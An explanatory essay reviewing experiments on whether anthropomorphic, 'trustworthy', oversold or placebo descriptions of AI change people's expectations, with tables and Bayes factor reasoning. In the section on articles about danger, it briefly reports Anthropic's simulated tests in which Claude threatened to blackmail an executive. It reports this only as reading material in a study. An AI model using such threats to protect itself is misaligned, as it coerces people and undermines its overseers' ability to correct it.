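Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of writing style on 815 people in the United States who had never taken a course on AI. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they used three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos or products. They shortened each set to seven or eight pages and wrote two versions of it. The human-like version used verbs that normally describe people and made the AI the one that acts. The plain version changed those verbs or presented the AI as a tool that people use.

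The human-like version of one article on language models says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". In the articles on recommendation systems, "smart engines" in the human-like version became "complex sets of algorithms" in the plain one.

Each participant read one set and answered questions about AI before and after. Two of the questions, which come close to critics' concerns, were about whether AI will be at least as good as doctors at managing medical treatment, and at least as good as teachers at managing children's education, in 10 to 20 years. Before reading, about two in five of those with a definite opinion expected AI to match doctors. Other questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, how well safety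 testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

The researchers compared how much each group's ratings changed, because the groups started with different averages. Before reading anything, people assigned the human-like description of a language model rated AI's effect on society 2.20 on average, and those assigned the plain description rated it 1.84. That gap is nearly as large as the biggest change any article produced.

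### Evidence for no effect

The experiment on calling quantum technology "mysterious" could not distinguish between no effect and an effect too small to detect. Hou and colleagues used the Bayes factor, which can help make this distinction. It is the probability of the data if the wording has an effect, divided by the probability of the data if the wording has none. Its inverse measures the evidence for no effect. Researchers usually call a factor between one third and 3 inconclusive, one above 3 moderate evidence and one above 10 strong evidence.

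To work out how probable the data are "if the wording has an effect", researchers have to say how large the effect might be. Hou and colleagues assumed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (τ) of one eighth of the scale, which is half a point on a five-point scale. If d is the difference between the two groups' changes and s is its standard error, the factor in favour of no effect is approximately

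√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(d²/2s²) × τ²/(τ² + s²))

The first part grows as the measurement gets more precise, and the second shrinks as the observed difference gets larger. For example, among people who read about recommendation systems, agreement that humans may lose control of AI fell by 0.75 points with human-like wording and by 0.69 with plain wording, so d is −0.06. The published p-value implies s is about 0.085. With τ = 0.5, the formula gives 6.0 × 0.79, or about 4.7, compared with the 4.88 that Hou and colleagues report.

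Across both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. Readers who saw "how they think" were not noticeably more likely to expect AI to match doctors (Bayes factor 4.9 for no effect) or to hold the AI itself responsible for harm (7.3).

The result for the remaining outcome, whether people expected AI to match teachers, was inconclusive. Among people who read articles describing language models in human-like terms, the share who expected this rose from 30% to 34%, with no similar rise among those who read the plain articles. The Bayes factor for an effect was only 1.6, and chance would often produce one result like this among 13. But this was one of only two questions about future ability, so it would be worth repeating with more people.

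The strength of this evidence depends on the assumed effect size. When Hou and colleagues reran the analysis with τ halved, the number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no effect dropped from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. They conclude that their results are not very sensitive to this choice, which is mostly true of the direction of the evidence but not of its strength. The experiment makes effects of around half a point unlikely, but it provides much less evidence about effects of a tenth of a point.

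### Choosing between products

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between invented products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two online health services. The researchers wrote two pitches of fewer than 80 words for each product, one in human-like terms and one in plain terms. Each participant saw one product in a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, and was then asked which they would trust more, which would give its users better output, or both.

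Of the two questions, the one about output comes closer to measuring expected ability. On that question, people chose the product with the human-like pitch 2,529 times and the one with the plain pitch 2,439 times, or 51% to 49%. The result for trust was also 51% to 49%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

People did lean towards the human-like pitch for some products, especially recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the first round, the pitches for these products used verbs of thinking, such as "know" or "decide", so the verbs might have been the cause. The researchers then swapped the types of verb between products. Personal assistants still did better with the human-like pitch when it used verbs of action, and verbs of thinking lost their advantage when the researchers moved them to language tutors and shopping apps. The type of product therefore seems to matter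 more than the type of verb.

A forced choice is an imprecise measure. Many participants commented that they distrusted both products and had picked the less harmful one, for example an AI that recommends hobbies over one that recommends investments. The products also kept their names in both versions, so an AI legal adviser called Judy still sounded like a person in the plain pitch.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge AI systems in cars. People who read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that such systems care about our well-being (p = 0.003). They also expected to learn to use the systems more easily (p = 0.048), but this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the eight statements tested. The label made no detectable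 difference to how competent people thought the systems were, or to how much they blamed the AI in three driving scenarios.

Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge a simple explanation for the effect on perceived caring. Their text defined trustworthy AI as AI that "should care about ethical norms", so participants who agreed that it cares may just have been repeating what they had read. If so, they changed their minds because of the definition, which is part of the text's substance rather than its framing.

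*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compares videos that introduce language models as machines, tools or companions, and reports that the companion version affects which mental abilities people think the models have. Here too, the companion and machine videos probably differ in what they say about language models as well as in their wording.

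### Articles about danger

Hou and colleagues also needed to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. They gave 97 people a "Doomsday" set of articles about the dangers of AI. One was a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and another was Anthropic's account of simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (36.87). For their average answer to six questions about AI replacing human workers, the evidence favoured no change (Bayes factor of 7.0 in favour of no change).

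The researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after participants read, which could have affected the result. If the later questions had drawn lower answers in general, confidence would have fallen in the other groups too, but it rose in all four. The next table compares the Doomsday group with the average of those four, using the published means.

| Outcome | Change, Doomsday readers | Average change, other four groups | Difference |
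|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society (five-point scale) | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing works (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.19 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.54 | +0.40 |
| AI will replace human experts (share who agree) | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Average of six questions on replacing workers (0–1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Doomsday readers' confidence in safety testing fell by about half a point relative to the other groups, a larger effect than their own before-and-after change suggests.

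The comparison with neutral articles also changes the result on loss of control, which Hou and colleagues call inconclusive for the Doomsday readers. Agreement fell in every group because the later questions were more extreme than the earlier ones. One, for example, asked whether humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell least among the Doomsday readers, who ended up about 0.4 points more worried than they would probably have been after reading neutral articles.

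The topic of a neutral article also affected readers' views. Agreement that humans may lose control fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by about 0.72 among people who read about recommendation systems. That gap is at least three times the difference made by human-like verbs, which was 0.12 points at most.

The finding that expectations about work did not change is less clear than it looks. The average combines questions about what people expect with questions about what they want, such as whether they would rather have an AI than a human doctor. After reading about the dangers, more people expected AI to put experts out of a job, but slightly fewer wanted an AI doctor or teacher, and these changes cancel out in the average. Each change is too uncertain on its own to count as a finding, though the rise in the share who expected experts to lose their jobs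 came closest, with a Bayes factor of 2.6.

Hou and colleagues left the wording of the Doomsday articles unchanged, so these texts differ from the neutral ones in facts, tone and vocabulary. For example, a story about an AI that blackmails someone is also full of human-like verbs. The experiment therefore shows that a text can change views in one sitting, but not whether the facts, tone or vocabulary caused the change. After reading, participants also used more human-like language to describe a chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this effect strong, but the factor they report, 2.67, is below their own threshold for moderate evidence.

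They chose articles about risk partly because earlier work suggested that such framing can shape views of AI. They cite Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, who reported in the journal Science Communication in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI. But support for AI and expectations of its ability can move in opposite directions. Someone who believes that AI will soon be powerful enough to escape human control may want its development to stop for that reason.

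### The same chatbot under different names

The most common form of AI marketing is a claim about what a particular system can do. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested such claims by having 162 Americans each use one of six chatbots, three from OpenAI's GPT series and three from Anthropic's Claude series. Before the session, a web page introduced the chatbot with a name, a release year, and scores out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read an accurate description, a third read the description of a stronger model, and the rest read that of a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might believe it was GPT-5.

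| Average rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How intelligent the model seems (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
| How useful and easy to use it will be (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed significantly on both ratings. On perceived intelligence, however, most of the gap came from underselling. A modest description lowered the rating by about half a point, but an inflated one raised it by only 0.13, which is well within chance variation for groups of 54. People seem to have expected a lot from a chatbot already, so exaggeration added little.

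Morabito and colleagues describe their procedure inconsistently. In one sentence they place the first questionnaires before the web page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap in perceived intelligence. In the rest of the paper they treat the page as coming first. That order is more plausible, because random assignment alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand tries (p = 0.0009).

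The participants then used their chatbots to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards the oversold group rated their chatbots lower than before and the undersold group rated theirs higher, which narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. Changes in the ratings depended on whether the chatbot had met people's expectations, and hardly at all on the quality of what they had produced with it. Overselling a chatbot can therefore disappoint people who would have been content with an honest description.

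Morabito and colleagues conclude that the description did not affect the quality of the work, but the model's true strength did. They estimate the effect of the description at 0.14 standard deviations per step, which was not significant, against 0.44 for the model. The uncertainty around the first figure runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the description could still have had an effect nearly as large as that of a better model. The quality scores were also rough, because they came from GPT-5, which agreed only weakly with human judges, though the judges agreed no more strongly with one another.

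Some behaviour did change on the acronym task. People with an oversold chatbot sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers were about twice as close to the chatbot's wording as those of the undersold group. This looks like the reliance that critics of enchantment worry about. But the acronym task always came last, so the effect may have grown with time or may depend on the kind of task.

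### Help from an AI that did not exist

Other researchers have tested the effect of the claim alone by telling people they had AI support when they had none, much as doctors compare a drug with a sugar pill. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI was adjusting the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told people that an AI was adjusting the pace of a letter-recognition task. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, told 28 students that an ordinary computer mouse had AI support. They made this believable by staging a small technical fault while "connecting" to the AI and, in one condition, having the students rest a hand on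 a fake sensor, and no student suspected the trick.

| Experiment | Expected, with "AI" | Expected, without | Actual, with "AI" | Actual, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, second experiment (75 people): correct out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Letters (64 people): correct out of 200 | 142* | 130* | about 180 | about 179 |
| Mouse (28 people): own performance compared with the other set-ups (1–7) | 5.6 | 3.6 | no difference in speed or errors | |

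*Average of estimates made before and after the task.

In every case people expected to do better with the AI, but they did no better on the puzzles or with the mouse. In the letter task they were 7 milliseconds faster and slightly more accurate with the sham AI, which Kloft and colleagues attribute to faster information gathering.

The table shows that people who believed they had help with the puzzles predicted their scores almost exactly, whereas those who believed they had none underestimated theirs. In the letter task, people underestimated their scores in both conditions. Participants were wrong to think that the AI made a difference, but this belief didn't lead them to overestimate their scores, although the word "placebo" might suggest that it did.

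The mouse result is probably inflated. The researchers described all three set-ups in advance and then asked participants how they would perform with each one compared with the others. Anyone who believed the descriptions would give the AI a higher score, and a student who wanted to be helpful had a further reason to.

Kloft and colleagues also tried to lower expectations. They told half of their participants that the AI was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress. These participants still expected to do better with the AI than without it. The published estimates imply that their expectations before the task averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, compared with about 4.8 for people who had read a glowing description.

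Part of the explanation is that people had not taken in what they read. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The others expected to get about 20 more correct answers with the AI, while those who had answered the questions expected only about 3 more. Even they expected to be somewhat faster and better overall with it. A warning in the middle of a talk may do even less, because nobody checks whether the audience has understood it.

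### Nobody seems to have tested "magic"

None of these experiments tested the language of magic, which critics object to most. *Imposing AI* (2025) argues that companies use magical imagery to set vague expectations, because it is hard to complain about a product that never had a precise purpose. It bases this argument on examples of interface design. Tully and colleagues found that people who see AI as magical are keener to use it, but they did not test different descriptions of AI.

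The central claim about AI is that words such as "magical" and "revolutionary" make people expect too much of it. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving people the same facts about an AI system, with and without such words, and then asking what they expected it to do.

Two results bear indirectly on whether mystery impresses people more, and neither suggests that it does. In their first experiment, with 255 people, Kosch and colleagues compared two stories about the puzzle AI. In one, the AI made the puzzles easier after mistakes, which anyone can understand. In the other, a neural network read stress from the participant's face through a webcam, and the researchers did not specify how it chose the puzzles. Only the simple story raised expectations significantly above those of participants with no AI. The students with the mouse expected no more from the elaborate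 story about body signals than from the simpler one about predictive software.

A single word can still change how people judge a system. Von Felten and colleagues report that Langer and colleagues found people judge the same system to be more complex and competent when it is labelled "AI" rather than "computer". In some uses, the "AI" label also made the system seem less fair and trustworthy.

A direct test would need to compare people's expectations with what the AI can do. Researchers could describe a real letter-writing program in magical or plain words, ask people how many of 100 letters it would get right, and then count how many it did. If the average guess was 60 after the plain description and 75 after the magical one, and the program got 90 right, the plain description would be the more misleading one.

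### Why some descriptions matter more than others

The results make sense if descriptions change expectations mainly when they give readers new information. A page with a model's name and scores does this, as does a story about an AI that tried blackmail. The "AI" label does too, because it places a system in a category that people already have beliefs about. Replacing "how they think" with "the mechanisms behind them" adds almost no information, especially for readers who have already used a chatbot, as 89% of Hou and colleagues' sample had.

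If this explanation is right, calling a chatbot "magical" should have little effect on what people think it can do, because the word gives no information about any task. It could still change how they feel about using one, and it might have more effect on people who have never tried the technology. One result fits the explanation badly. People who read a warning that an AI makes performance worse still expected it to help, even though the warning was new information, and inattention accounts for only part of this.

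### Years of exposure

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that human-like language could affect people gradually, through many encounters. Their experiment can't show this, partly because every participant had already heard such language. Someone who has heard for years that AI "learns" and "decides" will not lose those associations after reading eight pages of careful wording. The plain version therefore tests what happens when people read slightly less of the usual language, not when they have never heard it.

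A shift of about a tenth of a point would fit their data, and it could matter if it built up over hundreds of articles. Nobody knows whether it would, because even the Doomsday readers, whose views changed most, answered the questions right after reading, with no follow-up. A study would come closer to an answer if it gave volunteers a browser extension that rewrote AI news in plain words for half of them over several months.

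Claims about what an AI can do may lose influence as people use it, because users can check some of those claims. In the chatbot experiment, the oversold and undersold groups moved closer together after only three short tasks. Subtle effects are harder to check, and several students praised the "AI" mouse for moving more smoothly. People can hardly check systems they never operate themselves. Few patients can tell whether a hospital's AI reads scans well, so an exaggerated claim about it could last much longer than one about a chatbot.
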